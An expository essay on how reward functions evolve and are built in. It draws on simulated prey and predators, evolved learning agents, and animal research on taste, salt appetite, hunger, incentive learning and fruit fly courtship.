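*Evolution of Fear and Social Rewards in Prey-Predator Relationship* (Kanagawa and Doya, 2025) simulates prey and predators that are born, reproduce and die. Prey eat food items and predators eat prey. Both are circles that move around a walled square by pushing with their left and right sides, and each has 32 forward-facing distance sensors. Eating adds energy, while moving and staying alive use it up. Animals with more energy are more likely to reproduce and less likely to die.

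The reward that an animal receives at each step is

r = w(food)·n + 0.01·w(movement)·f + 0.1·w(prey)·s(prey) + 0.1·w(predator)·s(predator)

The number of items eaten is n, which for a predator means prey, and f is the force of movement as a fraction of the maximum. The sensor readings s(prey) and s(predator) give the closeness of the nearest prey and the nearest predator, from 0 for none in range to 1 for contact. The constants 0.01 and 0.1 keep the signals that arrive at almost every step from overwhelming the occasional signal from eating. The animal inherits the four weights, each marked w.

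Suppose a prey animal has a food weight of 10 and a predator weight of −20. A meal then gives it a reward of 10. A predator close enough to produce a reading of 0.5 gives it a reward of 0.1 × (−20) × 0.5 = −1 at every step, so ten steps at that distance cancel out a meal. The neural network that controls the animal's movements has random connections at birth, so the animal has to learn from these rewards how to find food and whether to turn away from predators.

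Each run began with 150 prey and 10 predators, all with weights close to zero, and lasted 10.24 million steps. Under the standard conditions, Kanagawa and Doya made five runs that differed only in their random numbers. The prey went through 473 to 501 generations and the predators through 47 to 59.

The food weight became clearly positive in all five runs, for both species. The weight for seeing a predator varied much more. In three runs, most prey evolved a negative weight, which Kanagawa and Doya interpret as fear. In the other two, most prey evolved a positive weight for seeing predators and a strong positive weight for seeing other prey. Kanagawa and Doya suggest that prey living in groups may not have needed to avoid predators individually.

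In one run, the prey split into two lineages after about 5 million steps. Prey in one lineage mostly had positive weights for seeing predators and each other, and they gathered in larger groups. Prey in the other had negative weights for both, were more often alone, and turned more sharply when a predator came near. The lineages lived side by side for millions of steps, until the one with negative weights became more numerous between 8 and 9 million steps. The other runs also had a mix of prey with positive and negative predator weights.

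The lineages show that animals with the same sensors in the same world can inherit opposite values and still survive. Grouping may have protected the unafraid prey, but the comparison covers only how the animals grouped and turned, not how often predators caught them. Five runs, split three to two, are also too few to estimate reliably how often fear would evolve.

Kanagawa and Doya then varied the predators and the food supply. When predators had wider mouths and could catch prey more easily, prey evolved both a stronger aversion to predators and a stronger attraction to each other. Scarcer food made prey less sociable but hardly changed their aversion to predators, perhaps because fewer predators survived as well. With extra food, most prey evolved a positive predator weight, but extinctions were common, so this result describes only the populations that survived, in 5 of 13 runs.

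Wide mouths also had an unexpected effect on the predators, whose reward weight for food tended to become negative. A wide-mouthed predator eats the prey it bumps into, so it may get enough food without finding eating rewarding. Kanagawa and Doya suggest that weaker appetites kept predators from destroying their own food supply. In one run the predators evolved high weights for eating and for seeing prey, the prey population collapsed, and the predators died out. Their explanation needs more testing, because a greedy predator would still tend to outbreed its restrained neighbours until the prey ran out.

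### Why the prey did not come to fear pitfalls

In another experiment, Kanagawa and Doya removed the predators and added fixed pitfalls that took 10 units of energy from any animal that touched them, a serious loss since prey need roughly 20 to 30 units to reproduce. But in all five reported runs, the animals evolved a positive weight for seeing pitfalls. In two more runs, the population died out. Food had built up around the pitfalls, and an animal that found plenty of it could survive three or four falls.

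Kanagawa and Doya conclude that active hunting may be important for the evolution of fear. But their pitfalls differed from predators in several ways. The pitfalls did not move, seldom killed outright, stayed constant in number, and had food beside them. Separating these causes would require an experiment with slow-moving or deadly pitfalls.

The reward equation also has no term for injury. An animal that falls into a pit loses energy but receives no pain signal, so it can't learn from the fall itself that pits are bad. Most real animals can learn from painful accidents, which reduces their need for an inherited aversion to the sight of hazards. But an animal can't learn from being eaten, just as it can't learn from the snakebites in Samuelson and Swinkels's swamp, and this is one reason to look for innate fear of predators in real animals.

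### Rewards for movement and the strength of selection

Kanagawa and Doya (2024), in *Evolution of Rewards for Food and Motor Action*, had run a simpler simulation without predators, in which animals inherited reward weights only for food and movement. Five runs of about ten million steps covered 300 to 400 generations. The food weight again became positive almost everywhere, and usually exceeded 4 on a scale from −10 to 10.

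In three of the five runs, movement became slightly unpleasant, as tiredness is, which might be expected because moving uses energy. In the other two, animals evolved a strong positive reward for movement. Kanagawa and Doya suspect that this reward helps newborns, which have never eaten and so have no other reward to learn from. A newborn that enjoys moving will eventually bump into food. The same reward could make an experienced adult waste energy, and they propose that future simulations let rewards change with age. In the later study with predators, prey evolved a positive reward for movement in every standard run. Like the thirst penalty, a reward for movement can help an animal learn even though it doesn't match the direct effect of moving on fitness.

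The earlier study also shows when selection has little effect on rewards. In a smaller world with more densely packed food, animals lived about 19 times as long on average, and their reward weights changed little from the random starting values. Almost nothing evolved when food always appeared near the centre. When the food moved from corner to corner, rewards evolved much as they did under standard conditions, and movement became mostly unpleasant in all five runs. When Kanagawa and Doya added a second food with a fifth of the energy, its weight was unstable, while the weight for normal food remained reliably positive. Selection can adjust a reward only if animals with different versions of it fare differently, and in an easy world nearly all of them find enough to eat.

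### Learning that no longer needs a reward

In these simulations, the animal keeps learning from its inherited reward function throughout its life. In *Breaching the Bottleneck*, however, Arnold, Suzuki and colleagues (2024) evolved agents that eventually learned without one.

Their agent has ten steps to reach a target, which it sees as if through a tilted camera. The tilt stays the same throughout a life but differs between lives, so the agent can't inherit a fixed rule for turning what it sees into movement. After the tenth step it receives a reward of 1 minus its remaining distance from the target. Each life contains 50 trials.

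The agents could evolve two ways of learning. One was a standard reinforcement learning algorithm that stayed off unless a mutation switched it on. The other was neuromodulation, in which signals inside the network strengthen or weaken its connections. The neuromodulatory circuits had access to what the agent saw and did, but not to the reward.

In the run that Arnold and colleagues analysed most closely, reward learning appeared in the third generation. Neuromodulation began to help in the fifth, and from about the tenth it could produce some learning on its own. Reward learning contributed less and less after roughly 100 generations and had almost disappeared by the end. The other four runs followed a similar course. The final agents scored above 0.9 out of 1 within 5 trials, whereas the standard algorithm alone took more than 3,000 trials to learn the task well.

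The agents' paths suggest how they learned so quickly. Late in evolution, they began every life by setting off in much the same direction. As they moved, the target appeared to shift in a way that revealed how their view was tilted, and they then curved towards it, often within the first trial. In effect, they had inherited both the first move and a rule for interpreting what they saw as they made it.

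Reward seems to have been necessary at the start, since performance stayed near zero for 1,500 generations when Arnold and colleagues left out reinforcement learning. The transition also had help that real evolution would lack. Many mutations were not random, because the program adjusted the offspring's network to reproduce what the parent had learned. Arnold and colleagues acknowledge that this is biologically implausible, as is starting with a ready-made reinforcement learning algorithm.

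Even so, the final agents show that flexible behaviour need not be learned from reward. Each agent works out how to reach the target during its life without being trained by reward, which is used only in the outer loop to determine which agents have offspring. An animal that learns its way to food or a nest might likewise be using a specialised learning rule. The lever test still helps distinguish such a rule from learning by reward, since a rule for interpreting a tilted view would probably not teach an agent to press a lever.

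### The inputs that the designers supplied

In Kanagawa and Doya's equation, the reading s(predator) responds only to predators. The program records which circles are predators, so every newborn prey has a perfect predator detector before it meets a predator. Selection only had to set the sign and size of one number. A real animal needs a detector that works from light, sound or smell, and that detector must either develop from genes or come from learning.

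The other designers gave similar help. Singh and colleagues let their reward functions depend only on hunger and thirst, or only on hunger and the state of the boxes. Batali and Grundy point out that Ackley and Littman's evaluation network received the agent's health and energy as inputs, the same two quantities that determined which agents died and which reproduced. These simulations therefore show that selection can tune a reward once a suitable input exists, but they don't show that it can find what to reward.

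Batali and Grundy made the task harder by representing each situation to their agents only as a four-digit binary number, with nothing to indicate which digits mattered for fitness. As in Ackley and Littman's design, an inherited network turned the number into a training signal. In a world where fitness followed a fairly simple pattern, the correlation between this signal and true fitness rose to just over 0.7 within 200 generations. Agents that could learn from the signal scored 0.58 on average, compared with 0.44 for agents with only innate behaviour. In two worlds with less regular patterns, the correlation reached only about 0.25 and 0.4, and learning brought no clear benefit.

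So selection can sometimes discover which combinations of inputs to reward. But the four digits had the same meaning in every agent and every generation, unlike the neurons that come to represent "my nest". Kanagawa and Doya's simulated prey are each born with a randomly connected network, so a gene that attached a reward to the twelfth cell in the middle layer would reward something different in each one. This doesn't settle whether genes could pick out neurons like the "my nest" ones in some other way.

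## Taste, salt and hunger

The program gave Kanagawa and Doya's simulated prey a perfect predator detector from birth. Taste is the closest equivalent in real animals. A taste cell responds to one group of chemicals and sits in a predictable place, and its signal reaches the brain along nerves that develop before the animal has eaten anything. If genes can connect any sensor to reward, sweetness should be the easiest case. Salt and food are harder because the same mouthful can help or harm an animal at different times.

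### From the tongue to the amygdala

In mice and humans, separate taste cells detect sweet and bitter chemicals. Sweet cells have a receptor that responds to both sugars and artificial sweeteners. Each bitter cell has many of about 30 bitter receptors, so it responds to a wide range of possible poisons. Nerve fibres carry both signals to the brainstem. The signals then pass through the thalamus to the taste region of the cortex, which sends fibres to the amygdala.

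Mueller and colleagues (2005), in *The receptors and coding logic for bitter taste*, tested whether a mouse's reaction depends on the chemical or on the cell that detects it. They gave mice a human receptor for a bitter chemical that ordinary mice hardly notice. Mice with the receptor in their bitter-sensing cells avoided the chemical, while mice with it in their sweet-sensing cells sought the chemical out. Since the chemical and receptor were the same, the difference must have come from the cells' connections.

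Those connections need constant renewal, because a taste cell lives for only 5 to 20 days. *Rewiring the taste system* (Lee et al., 2017) found that sweet and bitter cells produce different guidance molecules, which direct them to the matching nerve cells. When taste cells produced the wrong molecule, some nerve cells that normally carry bitter signals began to respond to sweet chemicals. This matching rule is compact enough for a genome to encode.

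Sweet and bitter signals arrive in separate fields of the mouse's taste cortex. In *Sweet and bitter taste in the brain of awake behaving animals*, Peng and colleagues (2015) made cells in these fields sensitive to light, so that light could activate either field directly, bypassing the tongue. Activating the sweet field made mice lick more, even for plain water, while activating the bitter field made thirsty mice stop drinking. Mice also came to prefer a chamber where the light activated the sweet field, and to avoid one where it activated the bitter field. These chamber choices are better evidence than licking that the mice valued the signal, because choosing a chamber is not a taste reflex.

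Whether a taste is attractive or aversive seems to depend on the amygdala. In *The coding of valence and identity in the mammalian taste system*, Wang and colleagues (2018) found that the sweet and bitter fields of the taste cortex connect to different parts of the amygdala. When they silenced cells there, mice lost their attraction to sweet and aversion to bitter, but could still tell the two tastes apart in a trained task. The brain can therefore identify a taste without treating it as good or bad.

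All these mice had drunk sweet milk as pups, and a clean test of innateness has to come before the first feed. In the 1970s Jacob Steiner put drops of liquid on the tongues of newborn babies who had not yet fed. Sugar relaxed their faces and made them suck, while bitter drops made them gape and grimace. Babies born without most of their forebrain reacted similarly, so the brainstem is enough to produce these expressions. But the expressions could be reflexes rather than signs of reward. Johanson and Hall (1979) came closer to a lever test in *Appetitive learning in 1-day-old rat pups*, where pups learned to push a paddle above their heads to get milk. Even these pups had probably suckled before, and milk offers fat and warmth as well as sugar.

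Taken together, the evidence here casts doubt on the claim in *What Can Different Brains Do with Reward?* that evolution produced no dedicated reward receptors. Newborns react to sweetness before they can have learned what follows it, and the same pathway in adult mice can make a place attractive. However, no single experiment here shows an animal learning an arbitrary act when rewarded with its first taste of sugar.

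### Several value signals in one brain

A sweet receptor may feed into specialized reward signals rather than a single, all-purpose one. *The neuronal architecture of the mushroom body provides a logic for associative learning* (Aso and colleagues, 2014) distinguishes about 20 types of dopamine neuron that connect to the fruit fly's mushroom body, where flies learn what smells predict. Each type reaches only one or a few of the 15 compartments in the mushroom body's lobes. Flies learn to approach a smell through some types and to avoid it through others.

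Different groups of dopamine neurons carry the fly's approach signals. Huetteroth and colleagues (2015), in *Sweet taste and nutrient value subdivide rewarding dopaminergic neurons in Drosophila*, found that one group conveys the short-lived reward of a sweet taste, while a longer-lasting memory of sugar needs different neurons and depends on the sugar's nutritional value. A separate group conveys the reward of water. The fly's genes thus appear to build several reward channels, and whether these form a single scale depends on how later circuits combine them.

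Rats have a value signal that food and water at least partly share. Burton and Balleine (2022), in *The positive valence system, adaptive behaviour and the origins of reward*, describe an experiment based on blocking, in which an animal learns little about a new cue if another cue already predicts the outcome. Ganesan and Pearce taught rats that one cue meant water, then presented that cue together with a new one and gave the rats food. The rats learned less than usual about the new cue, as if the expectation of water already covered some of the food's value. But Burton and Balleine also cite evidence that, depending on what the rat lacks, one food cue competes more strongly with another food cue than with a water cue, so rats also have signals specific to food and water.

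### A disgusting taste that becomes attractive

The value of salt depends on how much sodium the body already has. When sodium runs low, the hormones angiotensin II and aldosterone rise and act on the brain, and the animal starts to seek salt. Wild animals often run short of sodium, but *A Neural Computational Model of Incentive Salience* (Zhang, Berridge and colleagues, 2009) points out that laboratory rats almost never do, because their feed contains plenty of salt. An experimenter can therefore give a rat a shortage of sodium it has never had before.

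Robinson and Berridge (2013), in *Instant Transformation of Learned Repulsion into Motivational "Wanting"*, trained 12 rats to associate one metal lever with sugar water and another with a 9% salt solution, about three times as salty as seawater. Rats won't usually drink anything that salty, so a tube delivered the solutions into each rat's mouth. During training, the salt lever came out of the wall with a sound, stayed for eight seconds and went back in. As it retracted, the salt solution squirted into the rat's mouth. The sugar lever, on the opposite wall, came before a squirt of sugar water, and a third lever came before nothing. The rats received the same solutions whether they pressed the levers or avoided them. They soon approached and nibbled the sugar lever, but turned away from the salt lever, sometimes pressing themselves against the far wall.

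After at least 50 pairings, Robinson and Berridge injected the rats with two drugs that mimic a sodium shortage. The next day they presented the levers again, but with no salt or sugar. Within a few seconds of the salt lever first appearing, the rats began to sniff, grasp and nibble it. They pressed it more than ten times as much as on any earlier day, although the strong salt solution had always tasted disgusting to them. Over 80% of the rats also made the tongue and paw movements that normally go with a pleasant taste. Their behaviour towards the sugar lever and the third lever didn't change. Several days later, when their sodium had returned to normal, the salt lever lost much of its attraction, again before the rats had retasted the solution.

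Learned value alone cannot explain this. If the rat had stored only a number for the lever, such as −4, that number would have stayed negative until the rat found out that the salt now tasted good. Dayan and Berridge (2014), in *Model-based and model-free Pavlovian reward learning*, conclude that the rat must also have learned to expect a salty taste, and that its brain revalued that taste based on the sodium shortage. Wang and colleagues found the same division between a taste's identity and its value for sweet and bitter.

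Zhang, Berridge and colleagues had earlier described such changes with a factor κ, which represents the state of the body and adjusts the learned value of a cue. When κ is 1, the value stays the same. If the adjustment adds the natural logarithm of κ, a learned value of −4 becomes positive once κ exceeds about 55. But the same κ would also have made the sugar lever more attractive, so the brain needs a separate factor for salt and information about which cue predicts salt. Dayan and Berridge accept that the formula describes the size of the change but doesn't explain how the brain produces it.

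The mechanism may not need the cortex. Dayan and Berridge cite a 1982 experiment by Wirsig and Grill in which rats whose neocortex had been removed still changed their response to learned salt cues. This fits an inherited rule in the hypothalamus or brainstem that makes an animal approach when its sodium is low and it expects salt. Such a rule would be useful to wild animals. Robinson and Berridge mention reports that Kenyan elephants that have chewed salty rock in a volcanic cave follow the smell of the volcano's smoke back to the mountain.

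The rule may not be wholly inherited. In *Incentive Learning vs Dead Sea Salt Experiment*, Byrnes points out that the rats may sometimes have been slightly short of sodium, and that their feed probably tasted a little salty. They could have learned that salt is good when sodium is low, and applied this to a much stronger solution. Byrnes thinks this is less likely than an inherited rule but worth checking. One way to check would be to raise rats on feed with no salty taste and supply their sodium by tube.

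### Dopamine neurons before and after sodium loss

The change in value also appears in dopamine neurons. Verharen, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Limbic control over the homeostatic need for sodium*, recorded from these neurons in six rats as a tone announced a drink. The drink was sugar water three times out of four and salt water otherwise. They tested each rat once with normal sodium levels and once after a drug had depleted its sodium. When sodium was normal, the neurons' activity rose for sugar and fell below its usual level for salt. After depletion, the response to sugar was somewhat smaller, activity rose more for salt than for sugar, and the rats drank the salt water eagerly.

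Verharen and colleagues also found evidence that dopamine neurons do not work out what salt is worth. When they blocked dopamine receptors in the nucleus accumbens, a part of the striatum, depleted rats wanted salt as much as before. When they shut down the nucleus accumbens, rats started fewer bouts of drinking salt water, but depletion still increased their intake. The depleted rats took an average of 323 licks of salt water in an hour, compared with about 4 licks of plain water. Verharen and colleagues conclude that the switch from aversive to attractive must arise elsewhere, and that dopamine neurons register its result.

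Robinson and Berridge's experiment may still involve dopamine more directly. In a separate group of rats, a marker of recent activity in the midbrain dopamine region and the nucleus accumbens rose most when rats short of sodium were presented with the salt lever. Unlike free drinking, attraction to a metal lever requires a learned cue, and Dayan and Berridge cite other experiments in which blocking dopamine weakens attraction to such cues.

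### Reward as a fall in drive

A reward function for salt or food has to include the state of the body. The psychologist Clark Hull made an early attempt at this in 1943, when he proposed that animals learn whatever reduces their drive. Burton and Balleine recount that Hull combined hunger, thirst and other needs into one general drive, so thirst, for example, could sustain behaviour that an animal had learned when hungry. Experiments supported this only up to a point. A single drive also cannot explain why a sodium shortage made the salt lever attractive but did not change the appeal of the sugar lever.

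A newer version gives each need its own variable and combines it with reinforcement learning. Duriez, Bergerot and colleagues (2023), in *Homeostatic Reinforcement Theory Accounts for Sodium Appetitive State- and Taste-Dependent Dopamine Responding*, define the reward as

r = D(h) − D(h + k)

where h is the present level of something the body needs, k is the amount that a meal adds, and D is the drive, which is zero at the set point. Suppose that the set point is 10 and D = (10 − h)². Two units of food then have these values:

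| Level before eating | Drive before | Drive after | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 36 | 16 | 20 |
| 8 | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| 10 | 0 | 4 | −4 |

The same food is very rewarding to a starving animal, mildly rewarding to a slightly hungry one and unpleasant to a full one. With this drive, the reward for eating k units at level h is k × [2(10 − h) − k], so eating is rewarding as long as the meal is less than twice the shortage. At a level of 9, eating two units takes the animal to 11, as far above the set point as it was below, so the reward is zero.

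The formula also discourages an animal from making itself hungry in order to enjoy eating. If its level falls from 8 to 4, it receives a reward of 4 − 36 = −32. Eating its way back to 8 gives +32, but if this comes one step later, a discount factor of 0.9 reduces its value at the start to 28.8. A simpler rule that rewarded eating in proportion to hunger without penalising the hunger itself could favour repeated fasting and feasting.

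Before most of its food has reached its blood, an animal has to decide whether to keep eating. Duriez and colleagues therefore replace k with an estimate based on taste. The estimate starts at an inherited value above zero and moves towards the food's real effect on the body as the animal gains experience. They support the inherited starting value by citing recordings in which sodium-depleted rats had a dopamine response to their first taste of salt.

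When the simulated rats of Duriez and colleagues were short of sodium, they preferred sodium to potassium and produced larger prediction errors for salt than when their sodium was normal. The preference is weak evidence, because the researchers had adjusted the model until its preference for potassium matched that of real rats. The larger prediction errors, which represent dopamine signals, are a better test, although they follow fairly directly from a reward that grows with need.

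The one-variable formula also wrongly predicts that any extra salt will be unpleasant at the set point. Greenwood, Greenwood and colleagues (2014), in *Salt Appetite Is Reduced by a Single Experience of Drinking Hypertonic Saline*, found that rats on normal feed strongly prefer a 0.9% salt solution to water and reject only stronger solutions. Rats may inherit a liking for weak salt solutions in addition to the drive, or their set point may be above the level that their feed maintains.

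### Lever presses that ignore hunger

Experiments by Anthony Dickinson and Bernard Balleine show that a rat that has just eaten its fill often keeps working for food. If rats applied the drive formula to everything they expected, a full rat would stop. Balleine trained hungry rats to press a lever for food pellets, then let some of them eat until they were full and tested them all with the lever disconnected. Rigoli (2025) recounts in *On the origin of the reward function* that the full rats pressed as often as the hungry ones. When the lever delivered pellets again, the full rats stopped after a few trials.

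Rats pressed less from the start only if they had already eaten the pellets while full. Likewise, rats trained when full don't work harder when hungry until they have eaten the food while hungry. Dickinson and Balleine call this incentive learning. In the table's terms, a rat that learned to press at a level of 4, where the pellets are worth 20, still acts as if they were worth 20 at a level of 10, where they are worth −4. Burton and Balleine report the same need for experience when the reward is warmth or sex, and *Orbital frontal cortex updates state-induced value change for decision-making* extends the finding about hunger to mice.

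In another experiment, hungry rats learned two acts, such as pulling a chain and pressing a lever, one for food pellets and the other for sugar water. When Dickinson and Balleine then made the rats thirsty instead of hungry, only those that had already drunk the sugar water while thirsty favoured the act that had produced it. Neither act produced anything during the test, as in the test with full rats, so the rats had to rely on what they already expected.

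Even the link between hunger and food may depend on experience. Burton and Balleine cite work by Changizi and colleagues in which rat pups deprived of food did not start looking for it unless they had previously eaten while hungry. Pups deprived of water behaved similarly. In an earlier experiment, young rats going hungry for the first time ate too little to make up the shortage, but quickly learned to eat more. Burton and Balleine infer that an animal has to connect the look, smell and taste of a food with an inherited state such as hunger before it can treat the food as a goal.

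It makes sense that salt appetite would depend less on learning than hunger does. Sodium has a distinctive taste, while foods come in many forms. A young animal also gets hungry often enough to learn what helps. A sodium shortage can be rare and fatal, so an inherited value for salt is safer than trial and error, as in Samuelson and Swinkels's snake example.

### Why a cue can work when a lever press does not

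The rats with the salt lever behaved as if they could foresee the value of salt in a new bodily state, while Balleine's rats could not foresee the value of pellets. The difference between salt and food is unlikely to be the main reason for this contrast, because rats newly short of sodium have also failed to choose actions that would produce salt until they tasted it again, as Robinson and Berridge note.

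Byrnes instead explains the contrast by how soon the rat expects the taste. In this account, some circuits in the striatum and amygdala learn to predict particular bodily events, such as salt in the mouth, and a much larger one learns to predict overall value. The hypothalamus and brainstem receive these predictions along with signals about the state of the body. When the salt lever appeared, the rat's brain predicted salt as before, but because sodium was low, an inherited circuit now responded positively to that prediction. The rat therefore approached the lever before learning a new value for it. Predicted bodily reactions like this might also let genes influence more complex goals.

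A hungry rat that presses a lever still has to walk to the food tray, open a flap and start eating. Byrnes proposes that predictions of bodily events fade quickly over such delays and distractions, while predictions of overall value extend much further back in time. When the rat looks at the lever, its inherited circuits therefore receive little sign that food is coming, and mainly receive the value it learned on days when it was hungry.

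Balleine's first experiment is good evidence for this because it recorded both how often the rats pressed the lever and how often they opened the flap to the food tray. Rats trained when hungry and tested when full pressed the lever eagerly but seldom went to the tray. Rats trained when full and tested when hungry pressed slowly but often opened the flap. Opening the flap, the act closest to the food, thus depended on the rat's present hunger, while the earlier act of pressing the lever depended on its hunger during training. This makes it harder to infer a single utility function from the rat's choices. The smell of food near the flap might have caused the difference, but a more careful experiment in 1995 again found that incentive learning mattered more for the earlier act.

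Dickinson had a similar experience on holiday in Sicily. He ate watermelon one afternoon, drank too much wine and was sick that evening. The next morning he set off to find more watermelon, and felt ill only when he saw it. He had already acquired an aversion to watermelon, but it didn't affect his desire for the fruit until then.

Byrnes also has to account for experiments in which rats press a lever more as soon as they become short of sodium. In one from 1983, Dickinson and a colleague gave rats both salt water and plain water. One group got the salt water by pressing a lever and the plain water without pressing, and the other group had the reverse. When the rats later became short of sodium, both groups pressed the now disconnected lever equally often, so they can't have been pressing because they expected it to produce salt. They did press more if they had met salt water more often in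 that cage. Byrnes suggests that the cage itself led them to expect salt, which made them more willing to do whatever came to mind, including pressing the lever.

Other explanations divide the brain differently. Burton and Balleine propose that cues connect directly to states such as hunger, while the goals of deliberate acts connect to those states only through the emotional response to eating. This also fits the main contrast, but it does not by itself explain why opening the flap, another deliberate act, did not require retasting. Dayan and Berridge discuss a proposal by Daw and colleagues that the rat estimates the food's new value, but with so much uncertainty that an old habit controls its behavior until eating makes the estimate more certain. With fewer steps left before the food, the rat might be less uncertain about the flap than about the lever, so the flap result does not rule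 out this proposal.

Prior experience matters as well. When experimenters used weaker sugar water, thirsty rats favoured the act that produced it even though they had never drunk it while thirsty. Dickinson and Balleine suggest this was because weak sugar water tastes much like plain water, which the rats had often drunk when thirsty. An experimenter who overlooks such experience could easily mistake learning for an inherited ability to foresee value.

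### How illness and bad drinks change taste

A taste that is rewarding from birth can stop being rewarding. Loh, Hurh and colleagues (2024), in *Dopamine activity encodes the changing valence of the same stimulus*, squirted sugar water into rats' mouths and then injected some of them with lithium chloride, which makes rats feel ill. Other rats received the same injection a day later, too late to connect it with the sugar. At the next test, sugar reduced dopamine release in the rats that had fallen ill straight after tasting it, much as bitter quinine does in untreated rats. The rats that had fallen ill also moved their noses and forepaws more, a sign of disgust. Dopamine release stayed the same in the rats injected a day later. The aversion grew stronger with more pairings and weakened when rats repeatedly tasted sugar without falling ill.

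The inherited reward for sweetness may have survived this reversal. Suppose sugar still gives r = 10, but the rat has learned to expect illness afterward, with a value of −30. With a discount factor of 0.9, the prediction error when the unexpected sugar arrives is 10 + 0.9 × (−30) − 0 = −17, so dopamine would fall even though r had not changed. The rats' disgust suggests that the taste itself had become unpleasant, but we can't tell from the dopamine recordings alone whether the reward changed or stayed the same and was outweighed by the expected illness.

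Rats can learn to avoid salt without being injected with poison. Greenwood and colleagues gave rats only a 2% salt solution to drink for 24 hours. A week later, and again after five weeks, these rats preferred water to the 0.9% solution that rats normally like. In further tests they avoided salt at concentrations as low as 0.0125%, but they still liked sugar.

These rats were not short of sodium, so the experiment does not show whether a real need would overcome the aversion. Greenwood and colleagues injected angiotensin II, which made the rats drink more but did not restore their taste for salt. But angiotensin is only one of the hormones that rise in a shortage, and it works more strongly alongside aldosterone. Robinson and Berridge's rats had tasted a much stronger solution at least 50 times and still approached its lever when a simulated shortage supplied both hormonal signals. Most likely,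 bad experiences lower the everyday value of salt, but a severe shortage can override them.

### When the sensor is satisfied and the body is not

The taste system responds to chemicals on the tongue, which are only a proxy for what the body will receive. Duriez and colleagues report that sodium-depleted rats with no experience of lithium chloride like it as much as table salt, probably because the same taste fibres respond to both. Lithium does nothing to relieve the sodium shortage, and Loh and colleagues used it to make rats ill. A salt-hungry rat will therefore drink a mild poison because it tastes like salt. Few ancestral rats can have encountered lithium chloride in quantity, so there was little selection pressure for a more exact sensor.

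Artificial sweeteners do the same for sugar. In 1950 Sheffield and Roby reported in *Reward value of a non-nutritive sweet taste* that hungry rats learned a simple maze to get saccharin, which contains no usable energy. Since saccharin doesn't reduce hunger, this was a serious problem for Hull's theory, but it is less of a problem if the reward depends on an estimate based on taste. Suppose a rat at level 4 first treats a sweet drink as two units of food, making it worth 20. If the estimate moves halfway towards the true value of zero each time, the drink is worth 11 the second time and 5.75 the third.

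In real animals, feedback from the gut only partly corrects the value of a sweet taste. In *The gut–brain axis mediates sugar preference*, Tan and colleagues (2020) gave mice a choice between sugar water and artificial sweetener. The mice drank both at first, but within about two days they drank almost only the sugar water, because sugar in the intestine activates nerve cells that sweetener does not. When Tan and colleagues silenced this pathway, the mice no longer developed the preference. Yet mice go on choosing sweetener over plain water, so a sweet taste keeps some value of its own even after the gut has had time to correct it.

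The gut's signal is also a proxy for usable energy. In *Post-oral appetite stimulation by sugars and nonmetabolizable sugar analogs*, Zukerman, Ackroff and Sclafani (2013) gave mice a modified form of glucose that the intestine absorbs but the body cannot use for energy. The mice learned to prefer the flavour paired with it, much as they do with glucose.

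## Courtship and burrowing

A reward for sweetness takes only a short wiring rule, because taste cells are easy to specify genetically. Other innate behaviour looks far more elaborate. A male fruit fly courts females without having watched another male do it, and an oldfield mouse that has never touched soil digs a burrow with an emergency exit. The fly may be born wanting to mate and the mouse wanting a burrow, but genes could instead wire in the actions directly, so that a female's scent triggers courtship much as a dark shape overhead triggers escape in a mouse.

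### How to tell a goal from an action

A male that finds mating rewarding and a male that just reacts to scent will both court a female placed in front of them. The lever test can distinguish them, as it did for the rat and its sugar, because only the male that finds mating rewarding would learn to press a lever to reach a female behind a door.

Lever-pressing tests don't suit fruit flies, so experimenters usually test what flies learn about smells. They present one odour with the supposed reward and another without it, then let the flies choose. *A Fly's Eye View of Natural and Drug Reward* describes a version with alcohol, in which flies have two minutes to climb a Y-shaped tube with a different odour coming from each arm. A day after training, the flies prefer the odour that came with a mildly intoxicating dose, and they will cross an electric shock to reach it.

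An animal's willingness to accept effort or risk can also reveal a reward, depending on when it does so. Male flies that have just begun to copulate continue despite life-threatening disturbances, according to *Drosophila Corazonin Neurons as a Hub for Regulating Growth, Stress Responses*. They may value mating very highly, or copulation may simply be hard to interrupt once it starts. Effort or risk is much better evidence of a reward when the animal accepts it beforehand, through an act that isn't part of the behaviour itself.

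### The *fruitless* gene

A courting male fly turns towards a female, follows her, taps her with a foreleg, vibrates a wing to produce a song, licks her genitals and tries to copulate. Much of this behaviour depends on a gene called *fruitless*. To make a protein, a cell copies a gene into RNA, then splices the copy by cutting out pieces and joining the rest. Male and female flies splice the *fruitless* copy differently. The male version produces a working protein in about 2,000 neurons, or 2% of the total, while the female version contains an early stop signal and produces none. The male protein affects how those neurons develop by controlling the activity of other genes.

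In *fruitless splicing specifies male courtship behavior in Drosophila*, Demir and Dickson (2005) altered the *fruitless* gene so that each fly spliced it in only the male way or only the female way, whatever its sex. Males needed the male version to court normally. Females that had the male version but were otherwise normal courted other females, as well as males genetically altered to give off female pheromones, the scents flies use to recognise the opposite sex.

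Demir and Dickson overstated their case when they concluded that the splicing of this one gene specifies essentially every aspect of the behaviour. *The Sex-Determination Genes fruitless and doublesex Specify a Neural Substrate* points out that these females court less than males do and never attempt to copulate, and that the circuits for courtship song also need a second gene, *doublesex*. The *fruitless* gene acts as a switch during the development of a nervous system that many other genes help to build, and does not itself contain instructions for a song or a chase.

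Stockinger, Kvitsiani and colleagues (2005), in *Neural circuitry that governs Drosophila male courtship behavior*, write that the male protein can "hardwire" the potential for courtship. The evidence supports the word, but it doesn't establish whether the gene hardwires a reward. The gene might connect female scent to the courtship movements, make contact with a female rewarding, or do both. The altered males do show that courtship responds to scent, which is a proxy for a fertile mate, so a fly that follows scent will court even a partner with which it cannot have offspring.

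### Why mating is also rewarding to flies

*Sexual deprivation increases ethanol intake in Drosophila* (2012) compared mated male fruit flies with sexually deprived ones, including some that females had repeatedly rejected. Given a choice between food with and without alcohol, the deprived males consumed more alcohol. Mating raised the level of a brain chemical called neuropeptide F, and deprivation lowered it. Directly activating the neuropeptide F system reduced the preference for alcohol, and inhibiting it increased the preference. Encounters without copulation did not reduce alcohol intake.

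The drinking results alone are ambiguous, because rejection might be stressful and flies might drink more under stress. The odour test is more informative. Males came to prefer an odour that had been present while they mated, and they remembered it long afterwards. The laboratory odour had no inherited connection with mating, so something about mating must have trained the preference.

A later experiment separated ejaculation from the other sensations of copulation. Inside Science reports that Shir Zer-Krispil and Galit Shohat-Ophir used males genetically modified to ejaculate in red light. The light passed through the abdomen and activated neurons that release corazonin, a small signalling molecule. With no female present, the males chose to stay where the light would come on, and they learned to prefer an odour that accompanied it. Repeated activation also raised neuropeptide F and made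 the males drink less alcohol, as real mating does. Activity in neurons that normally fire at the end of mating is therefore rewarding even without a mate.

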